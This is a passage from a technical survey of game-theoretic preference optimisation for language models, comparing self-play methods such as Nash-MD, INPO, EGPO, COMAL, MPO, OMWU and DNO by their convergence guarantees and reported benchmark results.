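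The advantage of a small β over self-play is less certain. Sampling error is at most 2.3 percentage points, but the win rate against RLHF drops by 7.9 points between β = 0.125 and β = 0.25 and then rises again. A smooth effect of β would not produce that pattern, so differences between training runs probably account for much of it. The policy with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others in the experiment, both with PaLM 2 as the judge and in the regularised game defined by the training preference model. An equilibrium policy should do this, but none of the 13 had been trained specifically to beat it.

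The same experiment included Nash-EMA, which trains against an opponent with averaged weights. At two averaging rates, its final policies won 47% and 32% of comparisons with RLHF, and the averaged models won 48% and 51%. These results do not support using averaged weights in place of the average policy.

### Online IPO and IPO-MD

IPO began as a method for fixed datasets. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that the same loss leads to the regularised equilibrium if the current policy generates both responses in each pair. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

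[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ)]².

Minimising this loss on data from a fixed distribution gives the best reply to that distribution. A policy that already minimises the loss on its own samples is therefore the best reply to itself, which is the equilibrium condition for the regularised game.

By that argument, training can stop only at the equilibrium, but it may not get there. If a developer minimises the loss completely on each large batch of pairs before generating the next, each round is a step of regularised mirror descent with η = 1/τ. In the running example, η = 10, which is above the limit of 8.6, so the policies spiral away from the equilibrium. Online IPO therefore needs fresh samples after small updates.

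IPO-MD samples both responses from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, whereas Nash-MD uses such a mixture only for the opponent's response. With a fixed mixing weight β, the mixture converges to the equilibrium for a penalty of τ/(1 − β), slightly stronger than τ, and the policy is somewhat sharper than the mixture. Both approach the online IPO solution as β goes to zero.

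### INPO: learning from single comparisons

Regularised mirror descent needs the win rate of each response against π_t, which takes many comparisons to estimate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid that step. Their method, INPO, generates pairs from π_t, asks the judge for one verdict per pair and minimises

[log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − ητ log(π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)) − (1 − ητ) log(π_t(y⁺)/π_t(y⁻)) − η/2]².

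The second and third terms together are the log-ratio under the mixture that appears in the update. As in iterated IPO, a single verdict is a noisy target, but the noise averages out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss has the same unique minimiser as one that uses exact win rates, provided both responses come from π_t. Setting τ = 0 turns INPO into iterated IPO.

The final policy's divergence from the regularised equilibrium provably shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of training iterations. The proof assumes that log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) stays within fixed limits throughout training. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody has verified this assumption and that doing so would be hard.

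In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained for three rounds. For each prompt it generated eight responses, and a preference model ran a knockout tournament to find the best and worst. This takes 11 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. All methods in the table used the same preference model, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates are length-controlled:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
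|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5% | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO without the KL penalty | 41.6% | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8 | 8.43 |

INPO's win rate of 42.6% is 9.8 points above SPPO's, but the penalty accounts for only one of those points. Without the penalty, INPO has the same loss as iterated IPO and still beats SPPO easily, whereas Wu and colleagues found that SPPO beat iterated IPO after three rounds. The ranking of the methods seems to depend on the implementation, the preference model and the settings at least as much as on the loss. Replacing the preference model with a Bradley–Terry reward model lowered INPO's win rate to 37.6%, a much larger drop than removing the penalty caused.

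INPO's lead over SPPO was also smaller for a Llama model that had already gone through RLHF, where INPO scored 41.8% and SPPO 39.2%. On six academic tests, INPO raised the original starting model's average score from 55.5 to 60.0, while SPPO raised it to 59.5.

The settings are again far outside the range the theory covers. In the notation used here, Zhang and colleagues chose η = 200 and τ of about 0.0017. On the running example, regularised mirror descent with this τ converges only if η is below about 0.3. The experiment therefore shows that INPO's loss trains a good model in three rounds, but not that the penalty made the model converge.

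### EGPO: looking one step ahead

The outward drift arises because each update responds to the current policy, which has already moved by the time the update is complete. An extragradient method corrects for this by trying the update first and then responding to the policy it would produce. Zhou and colleagues apply this idea, which Cen and colleagues had analysed for regularised games in 2021, in two half-steps:

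1. Compute a look-ahead policy π_{t+½}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y≻π_t)).
2. Return to π_t and update against the look-ahead policy: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y≻π_{t+½})).

With exact win rates, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium after T iterations is at most (1 − ητ)^T times its starting value. This is called linear convergence because the logarithm of the bound falls linearly with T. In the long run, this bound shrinks much faster than the 1/T bounds for Nash-MD and INPO.

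In the running example, the benefit depends on τ. With η = 1 and τ = 0.1, EGPO reduces the divergence near the equilibrium by 20% per round, against 18% for regularised mirror descent, a gain too small to justify the second half-step. With τ = 0.01 the reductions are 3.1% and 0.9%, so the look-ahead step accounts for most of the damping when the penalty is weak. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The two methods performed similarly under stronger penalties, and EGPO's advantage was largest at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty they tried.

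The theorem requires η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. For three responses and τ = 0.1, η can be at most 0.14, and reducing the error tenfold takes 163 rounds. For 10,000 responses it would take about 460,000 rounds, and a language model can produce vastly more than 10,000 responses. The dependence on n seems to come from a loose inequality in the proof, which bounds the preference table by the sum of a row. That sum can be as large as n, but a bound using the largest entry, which is at most 1, is enough. Replacing n by 1 gives a limit on η of 1/(τ + 3) for any number of responses.

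The guarantee also covers noisy win rates if the errors average zero, are independent across responses and rarely exceed a few multiples of σ. The convergence rate stays the same, but the bound gains a constant, 4σ² log(3n)/τ, that more rounds cannot remove. With three responses and τ = 0.1, keeping this constant below 0.01 requires σ of about 0.01, or roughly 2,500 comparisons per response in each half-step. The guarantee does not cover a preference model's systematic errors, which do not average zero however many comparisons the developer makes.

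### Training EGPO without an inner loop

Many methods define a new loss in every round and assume that training minimises it completely before the next round. In practice, developers take a limited number of gradient steps and the errors accumulate. Zhou and colleagues avoid this nested optimisation by showing that each half-step of EGPO equals one gradient step on a form of the IPO loss:

[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y')) − (P(y≻y'') − P(y'≻y''))/τ]².

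Here y and y' are drawn uniformly from all possible responses, and y'' comes from the opponent, which is π_t in the first half-step and π_{t+½} in the second. The equivalence is exact if every response has its own adjustable parameter, but a neural network shares parameters between responses. Most texts drawn uniformly from all possible ones would be gibberish, so in the experiments y and y' were sampled from the current policy at temperature 2, with each token chosen from the ten most likely.

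Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety-related prompts for ten epochs. A second Gemma model, fine-tuned to compare responses, defined the true preferences for both training and testing, so the results measure how well each method optimises a known preference function. They selected each method's two best checkpoints by win rate against the reference policy, then compared those checkpoints directly:

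| Method | Best win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD, IPO-style loss | 72.9% | 53–56% |
| Regularised mirror descent, IPO-style loss | 72.8% | 56–58% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 51–53% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 74% |

EGPO beats every rival, though it beats MPO, which the next section covers, only narrowly. Against the reference policy, the two versions of Nash-MD differ by 17.7 points, while EGPO leads the better version by only 4.5. This suggests that how developers implement an update can matter more than which update they choose. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that EGPO effectively uses two iterations for every update.

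They also report that MPO beats Nash-MD directly but does slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy, which they describe as non-transitive behaviour. This is evidence against the idea that a single score per policy can explain the preferences, but it isn't a cycle, since both methods beat the reference.

### Penalties that affect length

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is known as reverse KL, but others can be used. Tang and colleagues' RSPO adds the penalty to SPPO's loss as a separate term, which makes alternatives easy to compare. Reverse KL averages over responses from the trained policy. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over responses from the reference and penalises the policy for giving them low probability. If the reference gives responses A, B and C equally often, a policy that always gives A has a reverse KL of 1.10 but an infinite forward KL, because it never gives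 B or C.

Tang and colleagues found that, on Mistral-7B, forward KL made responses shorter, while reverse KL raised the raw win rate. RSPO's lead over SPPO in length-controlled win rate, described earlier, came from combining the two penalties. Part of that lead may therefore reflect control over length, which the combined penalty influences even though it does not directly depend on word count.

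### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The running example shows the trade-off. The table uses an even reference policy. The last column shows how much the divergence from the regularised equilibrium changes per round, close to that equilibrium, under regularised mirror descent with η = 1:

| τ | A | B | C | Best opponent, original game | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 30.8% | 32.6% | 59.1% | −98% |
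| 0.1 | 43.4% | 14.8% | 41.8% | 51.7% | −18% |
| 0.01 | 30.6% | 13.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% | −0.9% |
| 0.001 | 28.8% | 14.2% | 57.0% | 50.04% | +0.9% |

At τ = 1 the policy converges almost immediately but barely improves on the reference. At τ = 0.001 the target is nearly perfect, but the policy moves away from it. A smaller step size would restore convergence but would require many more rounds.

Values of τ tuned for RLHF do not transfer directly to the preference game. Rewards can differ by any amount, while two win rates differ by at most one, so the same τ restrains a policy more in the game. Munos and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.2 for their RLHF baseline and chose 0.05, but for the game-based methods they tried 0.005 to 0.02 and chose 0.008. Zhang and colleagues set τ so that its product with the step size η was one third, which makes each update mix the reference and current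 policies with weights of one third and two thirds. A developer who changes η should also check ητ, because it determines how strongly each update pulls the policy back toward the reference.

If τ is too large, the divergence from the reference soon stops rising, the win rate against the reference levels off at a low value, and a run with a smaller τ produces a better model according to an independent judge. If τ is too small, the divergence keeps rising, and comparing the latest model with old checkpoints helps to distinguish two possible problems. If the training preference model starts to rank an old checkpoint above the latest model, the policy may be cycling, and a larger τ or a smaller η can help. If the training preference model keeps ranking the latest model higher but an independent judge does not, the policy is probably exploiting the preference model's errors. A smaller η would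 only delay that, so the developer needs a stronger penalty or new comparisons on the latest responses.

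## Reaching the equilibrium of the original game

A fixed KL penalty makes the latest policy converge, but to one that some opponents can still beat more than half the time. Researchers have tried to remove this bias either by keeping the penalty and moving the reference policy, or by dropping the penalty and changing the update so that the policy no longer spirals outwards.

### Moving the reference policy

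The first approach repeats three steps:

1. Solve the regularised game with the current reference policy.
2. Make the solution the new reference policy.
3. Return to step 1 with the same penalty strength τ.

The table applies this to the running example with τ = 0.1 and an even starting policy. The fifth column gives KL(π⋆‖π), the divergence of the original equilibrium from the policy. The last column gives the best opponent in the original game and its win rate.

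| Games solved | A | B | C | Divergence | Best opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.143 | Always A, 60.0% |
| 1 | 43.4% | 14.8% | 41.8% | 0.054 | Always A, 51.7% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 9.3% | 52.3% | 0.027 | Always C, 52.0% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 9.2% | 60.0% | 0.014 | Always C, 51.2% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 11.3% | 62.5% | 0.007 | Always B, 52.1% |
| Equilibrium | 28.6% | 14.3% | 57.1% | 0 | Any, 50.0% |

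After the first game, each new game roughly halves the divergence. The best opponent's win rate falls less steadily because the policy still circles the equilibrium as it approaches. A developer who tracked only that win rate might conclude after the fourth game that training had stopped working.

### Why each reference change helps

Let π be the equilibrium of the regularised game with reference π_ref. The proof that π is at least as close to π⋆ as π_ref was takes three steps:

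1. Since π is the best penalised reply to itself, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals P(y≻π)/τ minus a constant.
2. Average this over responses from π⋆, then over responses from π, and subtract. The result is KL(π⋆‖π_ref) − KL(π⋆‖π) − KL(π‖π_ref) = [P(π⋆≻π) − ½]/τ.
3. The right-hand side cannot be negative, because π⋆ wins at least half the time against any policy. Therefore KL(π⋆‖π) ≤ KL(π⋆‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref).

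In the first game above, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.089, which accounts for the whole fall from 0.143 to 0.054.

The multiplicative-weights update raises the divergence on a cycle. It rewards responses that beat the old policy, whereas solving the regularised game rewards responses that beat the new policy.

The inequality holds for any τ above zero, so the penalty need not shrink over time. Near the equilibrium of the running example, each solved game multiplies the divergence by about τ²/(τ² + ω²), where ω, the speed at which the cycle turns the policy, is about 0.107. This factor is 0.99 for τ = 1, 0.47 for τ = 0.1 and 0.009 for τ = 0.01. A weaker penalty therefore needs fewer reference changes, but each game takes longer to solve. With the best step size, each update of regularised mirror descent multiplies the distance to the game's solution by ω²/(τ² + ω²), which is 0.01, 0.53 and 0.99 for the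 same three values of τ.

### COMAL

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues turned this procedure, known in optimisation as the conceptual prox-method, into the Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm (COMAL). COMAL can use any method that solves the regularised game. Their implementation runs several rounds of INPO with a fixed reference policy, replaces the reference with the resulting policy, and repeats.

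They prove that the latest policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but they give a convergence rate only for the inner game. If η is at most τ/(τ² + ½), each update multiplies the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ/2. With τ = 0.1, η can be up to about 0.2, and the largest allowed η guarantees a tenfold reduction in the divergence within 234 updates.

The theorem assumes that some equilibrium has full support, meaning that it gives positive probability to every response the starting policy can produce. This keeps each response's probability above a fixed limit, 5.3% in the running example. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues call the assumption mild, but it fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner and there are no ties, because the only equilibrium then always produces the winner. The method still reaches the equilibrium in that case. If the winner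 beats every other response with probability at least ½ + δ, and π gives the other responses total probability p, step 3 gains at least an extra δp/τ. These gains cannot add up to more than the starting divergence, so p must go to zero.

A second theorem allows approximate inner solutions, provided the error in game t is at most a constant divided by t⁴. With the constants in the proof, the first game of the running example would need an error of about 10⁻³⁵, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve. Such accuracy is unnecessary in practice, since Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues reached the equilibrium in their three-response test with only 25 inner updates per reference and a step size above their theorem's limit.

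For the language-model experiment, they trained Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on instructions from UltraFeedback. They split the instructions into six parts of about 10,000 and used one part per iteration, for up to 42 iterations. In each iteration the model gave five responses per instruction, and an 8-billion-parameter pairwise preference model picked the best and worst. COMAL shared its first 12 iterations with an INPO run that had stopped improving, then moved the reference. The same preference model judged the results on AlpacaEval's instructions:

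| Opponent | COMAL's win rate, best checkpoints | COMAL's win rate, last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| DPO | 70.6% | 67.8% |
| IPO | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO, η = 100 | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| INPO, η = 500 | 51.3% | 56.8% |

With 805 instructions, 51.3% is too close to one half to count as a win, but COMAL's lead over both INPO runs at the last checkpoint is clear. Both INPO runs declined after the fifth pass through the data, while COMAL improved until the sixth. Moving the reference may not be the only reason for this difference. At the same point, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues cut η from 500 to 100 to make training more stable, and the smaller step could also have delayed the decline.

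The table also does not show whether COMAL reached equilibrium. COMAL beat every model in the comparison, but nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat it. The step size was also about 375,000 times the theorem's limit, with η = 500 and ητ = 1/3.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, use a similar scheme, MPO. The "magnet" is the reference policy. Each update maximises

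(average of P(y≻π_k) for y drawn from π) − τ KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_k).

MPO's update is regularised mirror descent with step size η/(1 + ητ). If η is small enough, each update shrinks the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by a factor of at least 1 + ητ. Since it is hard to tell when the policy has reached that equilibrium, MPO replaces the reference policy after a fixed number of updates, T_k.

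Wang and colleagues state that this converges to the original equilibrium as the number of replacements grows, but that cannot hold for every T_k. If T_k = 1, the reference is always the current policy, so both penalties refer to the same policy and the update becomes ordinary multiplicative weights, which spirals away from the equilibrium. In the running example with τ = 0.1 and mirror-descent steps of size 1, a policy near the equilibrium moves away from it with five or fewer updates per reference and towards it with six or more.

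The version for language models departs further from the theory. To save memory, the opponent's responses come from the reference policy, and Wang and colleagues replace the opponent and the reference together. The opponent therefore stays fixed between replacements, and training approaches the best penalised reply to it:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻π_ref)/τ).

This is a multiplicative-weights update with η = 1/τ. Near the equilibrium of the running example, with τ = 0.1, it would multiply the divergence by about 2.1 at every replacement. Stopping each stage early makes the step smaller but does not direct it towards the equilibrium.

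The experiments still show that repeated rounds improve a model. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on safety-related prompts and scored its responses with a published model of harmfulness, where lower is safer:

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | HH-Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 |
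| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 |

GPT-4o preferred the third-round model on 79.5% of test questions and the starting model on 9.6%. When the model was trained on the same number of prompts without self-play, the figures were 30.1% and 15.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained against one opponent overfits to it.

In another test, keeping the reference fixed gave worse results than updating it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the bias of the regularised equilibrium. A simpler explanation is that each new reference lets the policy move further from the starting model, as a weaker fixed penalty would. Preferences about safety are also unlikely to be cyclic, since they chose safety as a single, well-defined dimension.

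The gains in general abilities were small. After four rounds, a Llama-3-8B model's average score on six difficult benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.95, while its score on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell from 42.32 to 40.87.

### Predicting the opponent's next policy

Optimistic methods need no reference policy. They assume that the opponent's next policy will resemble its last one, respond to that prediction, and correct the error a round later. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, use two policies for this, the played policy π_t and an auxiliary policy π'_t:

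1. π_t(y) ∝ π'_t(y) exp(η P(y≻π_{t−1})), which uses the previous round's win rates as the prediction.
2. π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) exp(η P(y≻π_t)), which uses the actual win rates.

Combining the two gives a single rule, called optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU):

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(2η P(y≻π_t) − η P(y≻π_{t−1})).

If a response's win rate is falling, the rule extrapolates the fall and rewards the response less. In the running example with η = 1, this turns the outward spiral inward. Close to the equilibrium, the divergence falls by about 1.2% per round, whereas ordinary multiplicative weights raises it by about 1.1%. EGPO's look-ahead has a similar effect, but it needs new comparisons for each half-step, whereas OMWU reuses old ones.

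The language-model method, ONPO, samples pairs of responses from π_t, gets one preference judgement per pair and fits both new policies to the same data with the IPO loss. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average policy, but they deploy the latest policy, which they caution may not converge in their game.

Their theorem bounds the duality gap of the average policy by 4√D/T, where D is the largest possible divergence from the starting policy. This bound is too small when D is large. Suppose one response always beats all the others, the others tie, and the starting policy gives the winner a log-probability of −300, so D = 300. At their step size of ½, the winner's log-odds rise by only ¼ per round. After 1,000 rounds the policy still almost never gives the winner, so the gap is about 1, but the bound is 0.07. The usual argument gives a bound of 4D/T, which is consistent with this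 example and still improves the rate from 1/√T to 1/T.

The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and a Llama-3-8B model trained only on example answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates are length-controlled:

| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0% | 22.2 | 28.3% | 31.9 |
| SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5 | 38.5% | 32.9 |
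| INPO | 35.3% | 25.3 | 44.2% | 37.0 |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7 | 48.6% | 36.4 |

Zhang and colleagues link ONPO's lead to its better duality-gap bound. The link is weak because their experiments used η between about 67 and 200, while the theorem holds only for η up to ½. The final policy also incorporates the last round's feedback twice, so it has moved further than it would have after an ordinary update with the same η.

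In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fill the gap in the theory for the latest policy. They prove that OMWU converges to an equilibrium of the original game at a linear rate after an initial burn-in period, provided an equilibrium with full support exists. The full-support equilibrium need not be the only equilibrium.

The length of the burn-in depends on the number of responses d and the smallest equilibrium probability ε. The formula contains d²/ε⁶, and since ε is at most 1/d, this part alone grows at least as fast as d⁸. With η = 1, the whole formula gives about 1.5 million rounds for the running example, ignoring an unspecified constant. Earlier bounds were exponential in (log d)/ε, so the new bound is a large theoretical improvement, but it gives no useful estimate for a language model.

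### Turning the average into the latest policy

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, show that any guarantee for an average policy can become a guarantee for the latest one. Their reduction, A2L, runs an existing algorithm internally but always plays the average of the policies it has produced:

1. Take the next policy π_t from the internal algorithm.
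2. Play the average of π_1, …, π_t.
3. Observe each response's win rate against the opponent's average, and call it ū_t(y).
4. Recover the win rate against π_t itself as t ū_t(y) minus the sum of the win rates recovered in earlier rounds.
5. Give the recovered win rates to the internal algorithm.

Step 4 works because a win rate against a mixture is the average of the win rates against its parts. In the running example, A wins 60.0% of the time against the first multiplicative-weights policy and 59.6% against the average of the first two, so its win rate against the second is 2 × 59.6% − 60.0% = 59.2%. The internal algorithm therefore receives the same feedback as it would without the reduction. Its average policy converges as before, and that average is now the latest policy.

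Applying the reduction to OMWU with the largest step size allowed gives a duality gap of at most 4(log d)/T in a two-player game, where d is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. With three responses, 44 rounds are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, compared with 220 for ordinary multiplicative weights.

If each action is a 300-token response from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, d is 128,000³⁰⁰ but log d is only about 3,500, so reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 141,000 rounds. Starting from a trained model reduces this number. If the model gives the opponent's response a log-probability of −300, limiting that opponent's advantage to 0.1 takes 12,000 rounds, compared with 60,000 for multiplicative weights.

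The number of rounds understates the computation needed, because each round requires the win rate of every possible text. If each player sees only the outcome of its own response, the guarantee of Cai and colleagues weakens to roughly d^(1/5)/T^(1/5). Shrinking the gap tenfold then takes about 100,000 times as many rounds, and d is no longer inside a logarithm. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) improves the dependence on T to T^(−1/4), which would reduce the factor to about 10,000. Preference training is somewhat easier than this setting because the developer controls both players and can compare any responses they produce.

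The reduction also does not remove the difficulty of deploying an average. The policy it plays is still a mixture of all the iterates, so a developer must either store them all or train one network to imitate the mixture. Imitation is feasible in principle. If the network's distribution differs from the mixture's by at most 0.02 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of responses), no opponent's win rate changes by more than two percentage points. But a developer could train such a network once, at the end of ordinary self-play. Cai and colleagues note that one can run any no-regret algorithm and output its average at the end. They add a guarantee that holds in every round, which matters more to players who compete throughout training than to a developer who releases one final model.

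### What a neural policy changes

The proofs in this section rely on four conditions in varying degrees, and language-model training breaks each of them.

If the preference model's probabilities are not exact, self-play may not reach the equilibrium of the original game, whatever form the policy takes. More comparisons do not remove the model's systematic errors. If the model is off by 0.05 on every pair, even an exact equilibrium of the estimated game can have a duality gap of 0.1 in the original game.

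A neural policy breaks the condition of one free parameter per response, because changing one response's probability also changes those of similar responses. Suppose training leaves an error e(y) in the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If the equilibrium π⋆ has full support, a reference change still brings the policy closer to it only if the average of e under π, minus its average under π⋆, is less than KL(π‖π_ref). In the running example, this KL is 0.089 for the first game and 0.0135 for the third. Spread over a 300-token response, the third game's value is less than 0.00005 per token. The steps get smaller as the policy approaches equilibrium, so the same training error matters more.

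OMWU's linear rate depends on full support, which means giving every possible response some probability. The starting policy usually does this because it is a language model. The equilibrium is unlikely to, because every response that an equilibrium uses wins exactly half the time against it, and random strings of characters would have to do the same. The argument for games with a Condorcet winner shows that moving the reference can work without full support. The linear rate also varies from game to game, and Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 result that no single rate can cover every game, because OMWU's latest policy can converge arbitrarily slowly.

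A tiny positive probability also helps little when the policy is trained only on sampled responses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that online training that samples only from the current policy may take exponentially many rounds to find a good response that the reference policy rarely gives.

A neural policy only approximates the exact solution in each round. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) notes that Nash-MD-PG replaces the sum over all responses with one sampled pair, and the exact update with one noisy gradient step. COMAL's theorem covers approximate solutions only if their errors shrink quickly from one reference change to the next, which ordinary training does not ensure.

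These conditions are much easier to meet for a short list of responses. Hosseini and colleagues use an optimistic update in Nash Mirror Descent, the inference-time method described earlier, on N responses sampled for a single prompt. Every response has its own probability, and log N replaces log d. With N = 64, the 4(log N)/T bound gives a gap of 0.1 after 167 rounds of arithmetic, without any training. The result approximates an equilibrium only among those 64 responses and only under the preference model.

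### The guarantees compared

The table lists each method's guarantee under its own assumptions. MPO's linear rate applies to each regularised game, and its 1/√T rate for the original game comes from Chen and colleagues. They also give EGPO a rate of about 1/T in the original game, where the penalty must be weaker when the target gap is smaller.

| Method | Game solved | Policy that converges | Rate | Extra cost per round |
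|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Original | Average | 1/√T | Estimating win rates; storing every iterate |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Latest | 1/T | Sampling from a mixture of two models |
| INPO | Regularised | Latest | 1/T | Log-probabilities from the reference policy |
| EGPO | Regularised | Latest | Linear | A second half-step with new comparisons |
| COMAL | Original | Latest | Converges, no rate given | Several INPO rounds per reference change |
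| MPO | Original | Latest | 1/√T | Several updates per reference change |
| ONPO | Original | Average | 1/T | A second fit to the same data |
| OMWU | Original | Latest | Linear after burn-in, with full support | Keeping the previous round's win rates |
| A2L with OMWU | Original | Latest, which is the running average | (log d)/T | Representing the average of all iterates |

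## Choosing which responses and pairs to train on

The exact self-play update changes the probability of every response a model could give, but training uses only a few responses per prompt. SPPO, for example, samples five and trains on two. The choice of responses and pairs determines which parts of the update the model can learn. Rosset and colleagues published Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) both as an algorithm with provable guarantees and as a practical recipe, and the two versions select their data very differently.

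### The provable form of DNO

Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the win rate P(y≻π_t) of every response y against the current policy π_t.
2. Draw pairs of responses y and y' from any distributions the developer chooses.
3. Train the new policy so that σ((ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'))/η) matches σ(P(y≻π_t) − P(y'≻π_t)), with cross-entropy as the loss.

As before, ℓ(y) is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. After the last round, the algorithm returns the average policy.

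In the first round of the running example, A wins 60.0% of the time and B 43.3%, so the target for this pair is σ(0.167) = 0.542. The loss is lowest when ℓ(A) − ℓ(B) = 0.167η, which is what the exact update requires. This target does not depend on how the developer obtained the pair. The data can therefore include responses from a stronger model, whereas SPO and Nash-MD learn only from their own policies' responses.

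### The practical form

The practical version works with samples:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from π_t and add one from a stronger model, the teacher.
2. Ask a language model to rate all of them.
3. Keep pairs in which one response has a high rating and the other a much lower one.
4. Train with the DPO loss on these pairs, with π_t as the reference policy.

At the end, the developer deploys the iterate that does best on validation data.

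Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4-Turbo as both teacher and rater. Three rounds of training on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.8% to 22.6%. The better-known result of 33%, a record in 2024 for a model of its size, came from a separate run with six rounds and ten times as many prompts. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 26 points because it compares a raw starting win rate of 7% with a length-controlled final one. The gain is 22 points when both rates are length-controlled.

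### The large-margin shortcut

The DPO loss treats the chosen response as a certain winner, with a target probability of 1. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues point out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) that DNO's own targets cannot exceed σ(1), or about 0.73, because two win rates differ by at most 1.

Rosset and colleagues avoid this limit by multiplying the differences inside both sigmoids by a positive constant c, which doesn't change the exact solution. The loss then matches σ((c/η)(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'))) to σ(c(P(y≻π_t) − P(y'≻π_t))). A target of 0.95 requires c times the win-rate difference to be 2.94, so c must be 3.7 for a difference of 0.8 and 17.7 for the difference of 0.167 between A and B. With a larger c, training needs more data to reach the same accuracy. Discarding pairs with small differences lets the developer use a smaller c, which is the theoretical reason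 for the large-margin rule.

The experiments do not follow this argument closely. DPO's coefficient, usually called β, replaces c/η. Rosset and colleagues set it to 0.05 or 0.1, and Tsai and colleagues to 0.1. Since c must be at least 2.94 even for the largest possible win-rate difference, a coefficient of 0.1 implies a step size η of at least 29. With a step size of 29, the exact update would take A from 33% to 97% in the first round of the running example. In practice, as with SPPO, the amount of training determines how far the policy moves.

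Ratings introduce a second approximation. Tsai and colleagues note that a gap of two points on a rating scale need not mean a large difference in win rate. Ratings may also stay the same when the opponent changes. Once the policy gives A almost every time, C has the highest win rate against it, but a rater with fixed criteria might still score A highest. Training would then maximise a fixed score, as ordinary RLHF does. The rater sees all the responses side by side, so each score may depend partly on the other responses. Neither paper tests whether this dependence is strong enough to handle a cycle.

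### An independent re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues rebuilt the practical version from its published description and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, with GPT-4o as teacher and rater. Each of the three rounds used a different third of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts.

For each prompt, the model generated five responses, and GPT-4o scored these and its own answer on a scale from 0 to 6. The winner of a pair had to score at least 5, and the loser at least two points less. When the winner was the model's response and the loser was GPT-4o's, a one-point lead was enough, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly.

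Suppose the model's five responses score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and GPT-4o's answer scores 5. The 6 is the preferred response in pairs with the 4, both 3s and GPT-4o's answer. The model's 5 and GPT-4o's answer are each preferred in pairs with both 3s. That makes eight training pairs. A prompt yields no pairs if none of its responses scores at least 5.

Each round also reused up to 30% of the previous round's training pairs and 15% of those from the round before that. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge:

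| Model and opponent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, against GPT-4o | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| Llama, against GPT-4-0613 | 49.6% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 70.2% | 55.2% |
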